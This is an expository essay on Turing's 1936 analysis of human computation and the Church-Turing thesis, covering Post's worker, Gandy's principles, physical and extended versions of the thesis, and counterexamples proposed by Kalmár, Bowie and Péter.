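Hilbert's tenth problem remains settled only if no person can follow a method that goes beyond the general recursive functions. Church had reasoned about algorithms and logics in the abstract, without describing anyone who uses them. Alan Turing, a 23-year-old mathematician at Cambridge in the spring of 1936, learned of Church's proposal only while preparing his own paper for publication. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) instead took the real question to be what processes a person can carry out in computing a number, at a time when "computer" was still the name of a job.

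### A person with pencil and paper

Turing pictured someone writing symbols on squared paper, as in "a child's arithmetic book". He argued that such a person works within certain limits, and he designed a machine with the same limits.

| Limit on the person | Turing's reason | Counterpart in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Uses finitely many different symbols | Among infinitely many, some would look almost the same | A finite stock of symbols |
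| Sees at most B squares at once | Longer strings take several looks | Scans B squares |
| Looks next only at squares within L squares of those just seen | The person must recognise the new squares immediately | Shifts by at most L squares in one move |
| Has finitely many relevant states of mind | Among infinitely many, the person would confuse some | Finitely many internal states |
| Changes one symbol at a time | One can split larger changes into smaller ones | Changes one symbol in a move |
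| Acts as the state of mind and the visible symbols determine | The person is following rules | A table fixes every move |

Turing gave no values for B and L, because the argument needs only that some bound exist. As evidence for B, he pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. For L, he imagined an extremely long mathematical paper. A reader can spot Theorem 12 immediately, but to find Theorem 157767733443477 the reader has to compare numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil. Finding a distant square by its label therefore takes a series of simple steps.

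In a footnote, Turing gives a geometrical argument for allowing only finitely many symbols. He treats a symbol as the part of a square covered by ink, and measures the distance between two symbols by the work needed to move ink to turn one into the other. Any infinite collection of symbols then contains pairs that are arbitrarily close together. The limit barely restricts the person computing, who can use a string such as 17 instead of a new symbol.

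A machine with these limits can do whatever the person does, but it still scans B squares at once. Turing's standard machine scans one square and moves one square at a time. To see why this is enough, suppose a clerk uses the ten digits and a blank, and sees five squares at once. The clerk could see 11⁵ = 161,051 different combinations of symbols. The standard machine can visit the five squares in turn and enter a different internal state for each combination it has read so far. This requires a large but finite number of states.

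### Two small machines

Turing's first example is a machine with four states that starts on a blank tape.

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | blank | print 0, move right | q₂ |
| q₂ | blank | move right | q₃ |
| q₃ | blank | print 1, move right | q₄ |
| q₄ | blank | move right | q₁ |

In state q₁ the machine prints 0. In q₂ it skips a square, in q₃ it prints 1, and in q₄ it skips another square and returns to q₁. It repeats this cycle forever, printing 010101… on alternate squares. As a binary fraction, this is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or one third. Turing left the squares in between free for rough notes, which a machine may erase.

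This machine never meets anything but blanks, so it doesn't show how the symbols on the tape affect what happens. A machine that adds 1 to a binary number does. It starts on the last digit, in a state that we can call "carry":

- if the digit is 1, print 0, move left and stay in "carry";
- if the digit is 0 or the square is blank, print 1 and stop.

Here is its work on 1011, the binary numeral for eleven.

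| Tape | Scanned digit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1011 | fourth, a 1 | print 0, move left |
| 1010 | third, a 1 | print 0, move left |
| 1000 | second, a 0 | print 1, stop |
| 1100 | | |

The result is the numeral for twelve. A schoolchild doing the same sum would think "carry one", and the machine's state takes the place of that thought.

One can write a machine's table as a number. In Turing's code, the first line of the table for the machine that prints 0101… becomes 3133253117, and the whole table becomes a number of 47 digits. Turing used such descriptions to design a universal machine, which prints the same sequence as any machine whose description is on its tape. The universal machine's own table is fixed and finite, although the machines it simulates can have any finite number of states.

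### Paper with two dimensions

Turing moved from a sheet of paper to a tape in a few sentences, saying he thought readers would agree that the second dimension is not essential. Gandy complained that Turing had argued "much too briefly". In a column addition, each digit is directly below the one it goes with. If the rows are copied end to end onto a tape, the matching digits of two thirty-digit numbers are thirty squares apart, and those of longer numbers are further apart, so no fixed limit L on the distance moved in one step is enough for all of them.

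But the machine can reach the other digit over many moves. One can write each symbol on the tape with its row and column, and the machine can search for the address it needs, comparing addresses figure by figure. This is very slow, but it gives the same answer. Turing's analysis already allowed this, since he let the person jump to other squares as long as one of his machines could find them.

Dershowitz and Gurevich, quoted by Copeland in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raised a more general doubt by asking how certain it is that every elaborate data structure can be encoded as a string and every operation on it imitated. We can give encodings for tables, trees and diagrams. A guarantee for structures nobody has thought of yet would have to come from the limits on what a person can recognise, which Turing already took as premises. I think this is a reason to state those premises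 for more than squared paper, but not much reason to expect an effectively calculable function that no Turing machine can compute.

### How many states of mind?

A state of mind is surely richer than an arrangement of levers and wheels, but Copeland points out that this makes no difference to the argument as long as the number of relevant states is finite. Suppose the clerk who can see 161,051 different things has 40 relevant states of mind. A table with 40 × 161,051 = 6,442,040 lines, which a machine can consult, then covers everything the clerk might do, whatever goes on inside each state.

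The argument therefore depends on the number of states of mind being finite. Turing argued that if there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the person would confuse them. This is weaker than his similar argument about symbols, because he used ink to define a distance between symbols but defined none between states of mind. He also remarked that a person can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more symbols on the paper. The universal machine supports this remark, since it has a fixed number of states but can imitate machines with more by keeping their tables on its tape.

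Gödel disputed the premise in a short note published in 1972, which *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022) quotes in full. He took Turing to be arguing that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones, and objected that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". He argued that we understand abstract terms more precisely as we use them, and that we acquire new ones. The number of distinguishable states may be finite at each stage, but it may grow towards infinity during a procedure. Gödel's example was the search for ever stronger axioms of infinity in set theory, which assert that larger and larger sets exist. He admitted that nobody yet understood this process well enough to turn it into a well-defined procedure, let alone one that yields a function that is not general recursive.

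Kleene called the idea "pie in the sky". He replied that an algorithm is a fixed set of instructions that one person can communicate completely to another before any calculation begins. A procedure that depends on what the calculator will understand only later does not meet this condition. Hao Wang, a logician who recorded many conversations with Gödel, argued instead that how the mind develops is important, not how many states it passes through. If each stage leads to the next in a computable way, a single machine can follow the development by modifying itself.

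### The note of instructions

Turing's argument III does not rely on states of mind. A clerk can always stop work, forget all about it and resume later, provided he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagined a clerk so "desultory" that he does only one step at a sitting. Each note must tell him how to carry out one step and how to write the next note.

For example, after the first step of the binary sum above, the tape has 1010 on it and the note might be: "You are carrying 1. Go to the third digit. If it is 1, replace it by 0 and write this note again for the digit to its left. Otherwise write 1 and stop." (A full note would also mention blanks.) The symbols on the tape and the note together form one string, which Turing called the state formula. He assumed that an axiom in first-order logic can express how each state formula depends on the one before. A machine can then write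 down the state formulas one after another.

Argument III does not require a finite number of possible notes. The notes may grow longer and more sophisticated without limit, provided that one fixed rule determines how each leads to the next. This covers much of what Gödel had in mind. If the clerk gains a new insight halfway through, he either records it in the note or loses it when he forgets the work. A developing mind would fall outside the argument only if no such rule described its development, but then it is hard to see how the clerk could be following instructions.

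Scholars disagree about whether Gödel accepted this argument. Solomon Feferman thought that Gödel rejected argument I but accepted III, because a note is something physical and definite. Oron Shagrir thought that Gödel accepted Turing's analysis of mechanical procedures and objected only to basing it on the limits of human thought. *Intuition and Ingenuity* finds it artificial to divide Turing's arguments, since Turing himself described III as a modification of I. Turing supposed only that the number of states of mind one needs "to be taken into account" in computing is finite, and did not deny that there may be infinitely many.

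A distinction Gödel drew in 1965 seems to settle most of this. He wrote that whether there are finite procedures that are not mechanical has nothing to do with whether Turing correctly defined the mechanical ones. Finding new axioms by reflecting on the meaning of "set" takes insight, which an effective method must not require. So even if Gödel was right about the mind, his note is not an objection to Church's thesis. It would be an objection to the claim that people can discover only what a machine can calculate, but Turing's 1936 arguments were about people who compute.

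### Post's worker

Emil Post, at the City College of New York, described almost the same thing in *Finite Combinatory Processes* (Post, 1936), a three-page paper that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* received in October 1936. The editor added a note that Post had written it independently of Turing. In place of a machine, Post has a worker who moves along an endless row of boxes and can mark an empty box, erase a mark, move one box to the right or left, and tell whether the present box has a mark. The worker follows a finite list of numbered instructions, which specify what to do and which instruction to follow next.

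To write the number n, Post put marks in n successive boxes, beginning with the one just to the right of where the worker starts. The following directions add 1:

1. Move right, then follow direction 2.
2. If the box has a mark, follow direction 1. If not, follow direction 3.
3. Mark the box, then follow direction 4.
4. Stop.

For n = 2, the worker passes two marked boxes, finds the third empty and marks it. The number of the current direction has the same function as the state of Turing's machine.

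Post expected his worker to calculate exactly the general recursive functions, but he did not prove it in the paper. He also gave no argument like Turing's that every calculation can be reduced to such steps. He hoped for "psychological fidelity" and planned to examine wider and wider descriptions of what a worker can do, and to show each time that the simple one was enough. Until then he regarded the identification of effective calculability with general recursiveness as a working hypothesis, and he criticised Church for presenting it as a definition.

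### Why Church and Gödel found Turing more convincing

Church reviewed Turing's paper in 1937 and introduced the name "Turing machine". He compared Turing's notion with two equivalent ones, general recursiveness and lambda-definability. He wrote that Turing's makes the identification with effectiveness in the ordinary sense "evident immediately", without any preliminary theorems, while the other two are easier to build into a system of symbolic logic. This was generous, since Church had published first and had used the other two notions in his own paper.

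Turing's analysis improves most on Church's arguments at their weakest point, where Church had to assume that the steps of a calculation are recursive. Turing gave reasons for thinking that a step changes at most one symbol, drawn from a finite stock, according to a finite table. The effect of such a step on Gödel numbers is plainly recursive. It remains open whether Turing described human calculation correctly. Gandy said that Turing had "outlined a proof" of a theorem, and Copeland takes the theorem to be conditional: if the description is correct, Turing's thesis follows. Sieg later put the description into axioms. Turing's description is much easier to judge than Church's assumption because it concerns eyes, paper and memory, and anyone who has done long division has some experience of these.

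Church had failed to persuade Gödel, who, according to Kleene, seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's formulation. Gödel then called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt" and told Wang that before Turing "we had not perceived the sharp concept of mechanical procedures sharply". The analysis was of special interest to him because a formal system is one in which mechanical operations on formulas replace reasoning. An exact account of "mechanical" therefore allowed him to state his incompleteness theorem for all formal systems with enough arithmetic, not just for *Principia Mathematica* and related systems.

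In his summary, Church described a computing machine as any machine that occupies a finite space and has working parts of finite size, with the human calculator as a special case. Turing had instead started with the human being and imposed no such conditions. Wittgenstein, who knew Turing, wrote of Turing's machines in 1947 that "these machines are humans who calculate," which correctly puts the human first.

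### One class of functions, two theses

Turing's machines print endless sequences of digits, while Church's thesis is about functions of positive integers. To connect the two, Turing let the value of a function at n be the number of 1s between the nth 0 and the next 0 in a sequence. His second example of a machine prints 001011011101111…, which has no 1s directly after the first 0, one after the second and two after the third, so the machine computes the function n − 1. In an appendix, Turing outlined a proof that his computable sequences are exactly the lambda-definable ones. Since Church and Kleene had shown that lambda-definability agrees with general recursiveness, all three notions cover the same functions of positive integers.

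So for these functions, Church's thesis is true if and only if Turing's is. They still differ in meaning, because it took a theorem to show that they agree. A reader can understand either thesis without knowing the concepts used in the other, such as Turing's tape or Church's recursion equations. Turing also meant his thesis to cover real numbers and functions of real numbers, though he never wrote his planned sequel on the theory of such functions.

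Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, sees a further difference in that a recursive definition specifies what one could compute, but not how. He therefore does not count the recursive functions as a model of computation. This argument is convincing for definitions that use composition, primitive recursion and unbounded search. It is less convincing for the version Church used, whose rules of substitution and replacement specify which steps a clerk may take, though not their order.

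The joint name comes from Kleene's *Mathematical Logic* (1967). Kleene noted that the two theses are equivalent and wrote that he would usually call both Church's thesis, but he kept "Church-Turing thesis" for the version that deals with Turing machines. Most later authors use the joint name for either thesis or both, and a few prefer "Turing-Church". This usage is harmless when the subject is functions that people calculate by rote, but other authors have given the same name to claims about machines, matter and the speed of computation.

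| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Church-Turing thesis: a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can calculate by an effective method | An effective method for a function that no Turing machine computes |
| Thesis M: a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine can calculate | A machine that calculates such a function, by whatever means |
| Physical version: a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system as accurately as one likes | A physical process that no Turing machine can follow |
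| Extended version: no device is essentially faster than a Turing machine | A device whose advantage grows faster than any fixed power allows |

### Could some machine do more?

Gandy named Thesis M in a 1980 paper to distinguish it from Turing's thesis. Shagrir reports in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines* that the dominant account of Church's and Turing's work in 1936, which follows Gandy and Sieg, is that both wanted to characterise what a human computer can do. Turing's argument relies at crucial steps on the computer being human. For example, it assumes that the computer changes one symbol at a time, as a person does, whereas a machine might print any number of symbols at once.

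As Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, explain, Gandy considered only devices that are deterministic and discrete, meaning that they pass through separate states instead of varying continuously. He laid down four principles, which come to roughly this:

1. A rule takes each state of the device to the next.
2. A state consists of parts, which may have parts of their own, but there is a fixed limit to the complexity of this structure.
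3. The basic parts are of a limited number of kinds, and one can reassemble the state from them in only one way.
4. What happens to a part in one step depends only on a limited neighbourhood.

The fourth principle, "local causation", rests on the physical assumptions that parts have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. So only a limited number of parts can affect a given part in a given time. Sieg and Byrnes, in *An abstract model for parallel computations*, contrast this physical justification with Turing's, which traced his restrictions to the limits of human memory.

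Gandy then proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever a device satisfying the four principles can calculate. Such a device may work in parallel. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, every cell of an unlimited grid updates at the same moment, according to how many of its eight neighbours are "alive". A clerk could not make all these changes at once, but if only finitely many cells are alive, a clerk can work out the new pattern one cell at a time, and so can a Turing machine. The theorem also covers devices in which any number of parts act on the same region.

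The theorem holds, but it supports Thesis M only for machines that satisfy Gandy's principles. Gandy noted that machines obeying Newton's laws may violate them, because such machines may contain rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. He also left out analogue machines, whose quantities vary continuously. He tried to deal with these in an unpublished manuscript of 1993, where he considered an analogue machine built to determine which of the first thousand Turing machines eventually stop. Gandy claimed that its designer must already know an upper limit on how long any of them could run before stopping. The designer could then run all thousand for that long and see which stop, so the analogue machine would be unnecessary. Tien Kieu, who had proposed a quantum device for such problems, replied that his device would produce the limit as part of its output, with a small chance of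 error. Copeland and Shagrir regard the general question as open.

The agreement of so many definitions of calculability is not evidence for Thesis M, though it is sometimes offered as such, because those definitions were attempts to capture what people can do by rote. For the same reason, a machine that violated Thesis M would refute Church's thesis only if a person with pencil and paper could also carry out its steps. There is no evidence that Turing believed Thesis M. In 1947 he said that machine processes and rule-of-thumb processes are the same, but he had explained that by a machine process he meant one carried out by the type of machine described in his 1936 paper.

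### Could some physical process?

In 1985 David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed that a universal computer can simulate any physical system, and both described this as a physical form of the Church-Turing thesis. Deutsch meant a universal quantum computer. He pointed out that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a system whose quantities vary continuously, so the version in the table requires only that the simulation be possible to any desired accuracy.

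The accelerating Turing machine shows that at least the limits of Turing machines are not limits of logic. It takes one minute over its first step, half a minute over the second, a quarter over the third and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. To find out whether a given Turing machine ever stops, it proceeds as follows:

1. Write 0 on a square reserved for the answer.
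2. Imitate the given machine step by step.
3. If that machine stops, go back and change the 0 to 1.

After two minutes the answer square has 1 on it if the machine stops and 0 if it runs forever. No ordinary Turing machine can answer this question in every case. (People usually credit Turing with the "halting problem", but Davis formulated it in the early 1950s. Turing's paper has a closely related result, about whether a machine goes on printing digits forever.)

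Nobody could build such a machine if relativity is correct. If the squares are a centimetre wide and the first step takes a second, the scanner would have to exceed the speed of light at the 36th step. Even if the machine existed, it would not refute Church's thesis, because an effective method must reach its result in finitely many steps. Bertrand Russell, also in 1936, imagined a man whose skill increases so fast that each operation takes him half as long as the one before. He would not have an effective method either, because he has to complete infinitely many steps when the answer is 0.

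Other imaginary devices avoid the problem with speed. Brian Davies described a machine that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, which builds a still smaller one, and so on without end. This machine stays within a limit on signal speed but requires infinitely divisible matter. Relativistic proposals use two computers on different paths through space-time. The first has infinite time to simulate the given machine, and any signal it sends reaches the second within a finite time by the second computer's clock. István Németi and his colleagues suggest that people might build such a device one day. Copeland and Shagrir say that whether it is physically possible depends on unsolved problems in general relativity.

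The relativistic device has parts of ordinary size and no signal faster than light, but it escapes Gandy's theorem because it does not meet his requirement that each state follow from the one immediately before it. If the given machine never stops, the computer imitating it has no last state, so no state comes immediately before the answer 0. The initial state still determines the answer, which is why Copeland and Shagrir count the device as deterministic and think Gandy's definition is too narrow.

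Undecidable questions also arise in established branches of physics. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf encoded the halting problem in the question of whether certain quantum materials have a gap between their lowest energy level and the next. No general recursive function answers this question for all the materials in their class. This limits what anyone can predict about matter, but it does not provide a device that computes more than a Turing machine. Cubitt and his colleagues also acknowledged that their models are artificial.

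If an experiment revealed a process that no Turing machine can simulate, the physical version would be false but Church's thesis would not, because a clerk who consulted the process would be using something besides pencil and paper. Someone might then be able to read the answers to Hilbert's tenth problem off a piece of equipment, but there would still be no effective method, in Church and Turing's sense, for solving it.

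### Could some device be much faster?

Church's thesis sets no limit on time. A truth table for sixty sentence letters is an effective method even though nobody could finish it. The extended version is only about time. In Andrew Yao's 2003 formulation, if some device solves a problem in T steps, a Turing machine can solve it in at most Tᵏ steps, where k is a fixed number for that problem. With k = 2, a thousand steps on the device might become a million on the Turing machine. That is a large slowdown in practice, but mild compared with doubling the time for each additional digit of input. Another formulation lets the Turing machine make random choices.

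Quantum computers are the main challenge to this claim. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could find the prime factors of a number in a time that grows only as a fixed power of how many digits the number has. The time needed by the usual methods on ordinary computers grows far faster, but nobody has proved that ordinary computers cannot do as well. In the 2023 revision of his entry, Copeland wrote that the debate over whether quantum computers refute the extended version was still going on.

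A standard quantum computer computes no functions that a Turing machine cannot. A Turing machine, or a clerk with enough paper, can track all the numbers that describe the quantum computer's state and use them to calculate the probabilities of its possible results as exactly as necessary. For 50 quantum bits there are 2⁵⁰ of these numbers, about a million billion, and each additional bit doubles the total.

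## Proposed counterexamples

Critics have proposed counterexamples to both Church's thesis and its converse since the 1950s. A counterexample to the thesis would be a function that a person can calculate by an effective method but that is not general recursive, and a counterexample to the converse would be a general recursive function that has no effective method. Counterexamples to the thesis matter more, because proofs of unsolvability rely on the thesis and not on its converse.

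### Kalmár's double search

The Hungarian logician László Kalmár thought the general recursive functions were too narrow a class. His best-known paper on the subject, *An Argument Against the Plausibility of Church's Thesis*, appeared in 1959. He had already given the argument in Hungarian in *Az ún. megoldhatatlan matematikai problémákra vonatkozó kutatások alapjául szolgáló Church-féle hipotézisről* (Kalmár 1957), the text of a lecture from May 1956.

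He began with a function from Kleene's 1936 paper that is not general recursive. Turing machines provide a similar one that is easier to picture. Number the machines, start each on a blank tape, and let

ψ(n) = the number of the step at which machine n stops, or 0 if it never stops.

If ψ were general recursive, a Turing machine could decide for every machine whether it ever stops, and no Turing machine can. Some values of ψ are still easy to find. On a blank tape, the machine that adds 1 to a binary number prints 1 and stops at the first step, so its value is 1. The machine that prints 010101… never stops, because it meets only blanks and its table specifies how to continue from a blank in each of its four states. This short argument proves that its value is 0.

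Kalmár's procedure combines these two ways of finding a value:

1. Run machine n step by step.
2. At the same time, try to prove by any correct means that it never stops.
3. If the machine stops, give the number of the step. If the proof succeeds, give 0.

Any answer the procedure gives is right, since correct means of proof prove only truths. If it gives no answer for some n, then machine n never stops, and no correct reasoning can ever show this. Kalmár argued that Church's thesis implies that there is such an n. Since ψ is not general recursive, no procedure calculates it if the thesis is true, so this procedure must give no answer for some n.

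Kalmár found this consequence very implausible. Gödel's unprovable statements are unprovable only in a given system, and Church's unsolvable problems are infinite families of questions. Here one statement would be unprovable by any correct method, although the argument shows that it is true. The argument does not identify the statement, so it does not prove it. Kalmár also objected on philosophical grounds. He thought that statements about whole numbers describe quantities of real things, and that the thesis therefore implies a regularity in the world that people can never come to know. He called this a Kantian doctrine and rejected it.

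Kalmár did not claim to have refuted the thesis. On the first page of the English paper (reproduced in Ádám and Dömösi's *Kalmár László*, 1986), he wrote that one cannot prove or disprove it in the exact mathematical sense. In the Hungarian version, he challenged readers to name an n for which they could prove that the procedure fails. Nobody can do this, because the proof would have to show that machine n never stops, and step 2 accepts any such proof. But nobody could meet the challenge even if the procedure failed for a million machines, so the lack of an answer is no evidence that the procedure works.

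### Why the search is not an effective method

In *On some recent criticism of Church's thesis*, Mendelson (1963) replied that Kalmár had not described an effective method. Kalmár's procedure does not specify a single method in advance, and nothing guarantees that it will end.

Suppose a machine calculates the digits of π and stops when it has found a thousand 7s in a row. A clerk following Kalmár's instructions runs the machine and meanwhile tries to prove that it will run forever. "Use any correct means" is not an exact instruction, and finding the proof might take much ingenuity. One clerk might therefore find a proof that another clerk, following the same instructions without error, does not find.

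Kalmár's argument fails at the step from Church's thesis to an unprovable truth. Suppose that whenever a machine runs forever, some mathematician will eventually prove it. Kalmár's procedure would then give the right value for every n, but ψ would still not be effectively calculable, because an effective method must not require ingenuity. So the thesis implies only that no effective method will find all the proofs, not that some truth is unprovable.

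Kalmár anticipated part of this reply, the objection that his procedure is not uniform because different machines may need different proofs. He answered that uniformity is relative. Schoolchildren, for example, think that every arithmetic problem has its own method until they learn to set up equations, and group theory united separate procedures from algebra, number theory and geometry. He therefore wanted to keep uniformity out of the notion of calculability. But both examples involve a general method that one can write down before the next problem arrives, and Kalmár had no such method for finding proofs.

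His looser standard also counts too many functions as calculable. If correct reasoning can settle every question of arithmetic, then one can "calculate" any function that arithmetic can define, by looking for a proof of f(n) = 0, f(n) = 1 and so on. "Calculable" would then mean only "definable in arithmetic".

Kalmár tried to avoid the vague phrase "any correct means" by using axiom systems. For each machine that never stops, one can add a statement that it never stops to the axioms of arithmetic. Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof shows that this causes no contradiction, so some consistent system proves that the machine runs forever. Kalmár admitted that this doesn't remove the difficulty. If the machine does stop, the new axiom produces a contradiction, so one has to know that the machine runs forever before trusting the system that proves it.

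### What remains of Kalmár's point

In an essay on constructive functions, Sundholm (2013) prints two letters from 1968 about Kalmár's paper. Yannis Moschovakis, who had reviewed the paper, wrote to Church that its argument "may very well be silly through and through", but he was struck by how close it came to some late ideas of L. E. J. Brouwer. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, held that a mathematical statement is true only if one can prove it. He imagined an ideal mathematician who searches for a proof of a statement and notes at each stage whether the search has succeeded. Moschovakis thought that Kalmár's procedure is acceptable in one version of intuitionism, but Kalmár had used classical logic to reach his conclusion.

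Church doubted that Brouwer had influenced Kalmár. He replied that Kalmár in effect assumes that, for every n, either the statement in question or its negation has a proof. This is a special case of Hilbert's principle that every mathematical problem is solvable, which Brouwer had attacked. The comparison with Hilbert shows how much Kalmár was assuming, though he probably would not have minded it, since he found the idea of unprovable truths incredible.

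A weaker conclusion follows without that assumption. Suppose a general recursive function lists all correct proofs. Then a machine could carry out Kalmár's procedure, alternating between the next step of machine n and the next proof on the list. Since ψ is not general recursive, this search must fail for some n. So either no general recursive function lists all correct proofs, or some true statement of the form "machine n never stops" has no correct proof.

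Kalmár believed the first. He took Gödel's theorem to mean that mathematicians must keep extending their axioms, and he doubted that anyone would ever define "correct proof" exactly. He may have been right, but this is compatible with Church's thesis. *Reflections on Mechanism* (1988) distinguishes mechanical calculability from wider senses of "effective", which give different versions of the thesis. Kalmár's argument is a reason to doubt a version that Church did not propose, on which every function whose values people can find by any correct reasoning is general recursive.

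### Functions chosen by chance

In 1973, the philosopher G. Lee Bowie tried another way of going beyond the recursive functions. According to *The Debate about Church's Thesis and its Converse* (2010), he described a machine that selects a function at random from all functions of whole numbers. On most accounts, the probability that it selects a recursive function is 0, and Bowie concluded that the probability that Church's thesis is true is also 0.

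In a simple version, someone tosses a coin for each n and sets f(n) to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that f agrees with a given recursive function on the first k arguments is at most 1 in 2ᵏ, so the chance that they agree everywhere is 0. Because the recursive functions can be arranged in a single sequence, the chance that f equals at least one of them is at most a sum of zeros, so f is almost certain not to be recursive.

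The probabilities are right, but tossing a coin is not a method for calculating any particular function, because two clerks who follow the instruction "toss a coin" will get different values. After any number of tosses, a clerk has only a finite list of results, and every finite list fits some general recursive function.

### Péter's circle

Rózsa Péter objected that Church's definition might be too wide. She spoke at the 1957 Amsterdam colloquium where Kalmár presented his argument. *Péter on Church's Thesis, Constructivity and Computers* (Szabo 2021) describes her talk as a challenge from a constructive point of view, which accepts that something exists only if one can find it.

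The difficulty is the requirement that the value be derivable for every argument. Let h(n) be the decimal place of π at which the first run of at least n 7s begins. Since π begins 3.1415926535897…, h(1) is 13. A clerk can look for any value of h by calculating more digits. If π contains runs of 7s of every length, the search always succeeds and h is general recursive. If π does contain them but nobody can prove it, is h effectively calculable?

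A classical mathematician can say yes, because the derivations exist. A constructive mathematician wants a way of knowing that the search will succeed, and so takes "there is a derivation" to mean that one has a method of finding it for any given argument. But such a method is an effective method, and the definition was supposed to explain what an effective method is. Arend Heyting, the intuitionist who organised the colloquium, raised a similar worry about circularity in 1962.

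In footnote 10 of his 1936 paper, Church left the criterion of constructiveness to the reader. This doesn't answer Péter's question of how a reader could supply a criterion without already knowing what an effective method is.

To avoid the circle, one might accept a function only if a particular formal system proves that it has a value for every argument. If the system proves only truths, the resulting class is too narrow. One can list the system's proofs, and with them the accepted functions, and the diagonal argument then yields a calculable function that the system does not accept. In a passage that Szabo quotes, Kleene remarked in 1936 that, for this reason, a definition of general recursion must not supply a constructive test of whether a function is defined. If one instead leaves the standard of proof open, "constructive" remains as informal as "effective".

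Sieg, whom Szabo quotes in an earlier work, considers it crucial that Gödel dropped Herbrand's demand for an elementary proof that the function always has a value, and so freed general recursion from an "epistemologically restricted notion of proof". Church took the same side in his letter to Moschovakis, saying he had proposed the thesis in the context of classical mathematics, with no thought of constructive interpretations. He had, however, thought of the objection by the time of the footnote. On the classical reading, "there is a derivation" doesn't refer to methods, so the definition isn't circular. Péter's objection therefore succeeds against using general recursiveness as a constructive definition of calculability, but it doesn't affect the classical thesis or its converse.

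She did not produce a function on which the two readings clearly disagree. She remarked that nobody knew of a general recursive function outside the special types of recursion, and that it was therefore unclear what the difference between the readings would be.

### There is a method, but do we have it?

A simpler function shows that a method of calculation can exist even if we don't know which method it is. Let f(n) be 1 for every n if π contains a thousand 7s in a row, and 0 for every n if it does not. Nobody knows whether π contains such a run. If the digits of π behave like random ones, we should expect to search about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them before finding one.

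Yet f is general recursive, because it either has the value 1 for every argument or has the value 0 for every argument. There is an effective method for calculating each of these constant functions, so there is one for calculating f, but nobody knows which of the two methods it is.

The converse of Church's thesis fails for f only if "effectively calculable" means that we have a method. On that reading, functions would become calculable as our knowledge grew. For example, f would become calculable on the day somebody found the thousand 7s, although its values would not have changed. Definitions like that of f look odd outside mathematics. In 2013, when the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of the prime numbers was unsettled, Sundholm defined a taxpayer as Tony Blair if the hypothesis is true and Gordon Brown if it is false, and observed that the tax authorities would not accept the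 definition.

*The Debate about Church's Thesis and its Converse* reports that Bowie used the gap between the two readings to argue that whether something is effectively computable depends on how one describes it. Suppose that π contains the thousand 7s. Then f is the function that is always 1, which is easy to calculate. Someone who denies that f is calculable has to say that the same function is calculable under one description and not under another. That may be a sensible way to talk about what people know, but whether a function is general recursive doesn't depend on how we describe it. To compare the two properties, we have to treat calculability the same way.

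Constructive mathematicians reject the definition of f itself, because nobody can decide which of the two cases holds. Sundholm compares it to a chess problem of 1922 in which White is to mate in two moves:

- If Black has already moved the king or the rook, Black may not castle, and White wins by moving the king.
- If Black may still castle, Black's last move must have been to advance a pawn two squares, and White wins by capturing it *en passant*.

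One of the two moves wins, but the position on the board does not show which. Sundholm says a constructivist would reject the problem as ill posed.

The trick with the cards works for any single yes-or-no question, however hard, so a decision problem is interesting only if it covers infinitely many questions. The trick also works for some functions that are not constant. Let g(n) be 1 if π contains a run of at least n 7s, and 0 otherwise. Either g is always 1, or it is 1 up to the length of the longest run and 0 after that. In both cases g is general recursive, though there are now infinitely many possible cards. If we ask instead for runs of exactly n 7s, the argument fails, because some lengths might occur and others not, in no particular pattern. Heyting used properties that only finitely many numbers have. A finite list is enough to decide such a property, but we may never know which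 list is right.

Church's proofs of unsolvability show that no method exists, not just that nobody has found one. If "calculable" meant that we have a method, an uncalculable function might just be one that nobody has worked out how to calculate yet.

### Values too large to write down

We do have instructions for computing Ackermann's function, but nobody could finish carrying them out even for arguments as small as 4 and 3. A(4, 3) is 2^(2^65536) − 3. The number of its decimal digits is itself 19,728 digits long, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A critic may argue that a method that could never deliver its result is not effective in any useful sense, and that the general recursive functions are therefore too wide a class.

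The usual answer is that the human calculator is idealised. In *Effective computation by human and machine*, the calculator may use any finite amount of time and memory and makes no mistakes. This only restates the definition, but there is a good reason for it. If a method had to be practicable for every argument, no function of positive integers would be calculable. Even adding 1 would not qualify, because nobody could read a number with 10¹⁰⁰ digits.

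A more moderate critic might require only that the work should not grow too fast as the arguments get longer. This leads to useful classes of functions, but it requires a limit on the growth, and the meaning of "effective" does not determine what that limit should be. Church wanted to show that some problems have no method at all, and a broad notion of effectiveness suits this aim better, because if a clerk with unlimited time and paper cannot solve a problem by rote, a real clerk cannot either. However, a proof that an effective method exists may then be of no practical help, as with Kuperberg's method for comparing manifolds.

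A critic might object that nobody may know whether a calculation will take a day or longer than the universe has existed. The number of steps is itself a general recursive function of the arguments, but in general the only way to find it is to do the calculation and count. If the critic demands a primitive recursive limit on the number of steps in advance, Ackermann's function is excluded again. If any calculable limit will do, the critic has to explain "calculable", which leads back to Péter's circle.

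The value of A(4, 3) may not even be too large to write down. Gandy told Sundholm that during the war Turing proposed a competition at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, to find the largest natural number that one can write on a postcard. The expression 2^(2^65536) − 3, which equals A(4, 3), fits easily, but whether a clerk who writes it has given the value depends on which expressions we accept as names of numbers.

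## Numbers and the notations that stand for them

If a clerk may use any expression as the name of a number, no function is hard to calculate. Asked for the value of Kalmár's function ψ at 47, the clerk can write "ψ(47)", which is correct but requires no calculation.

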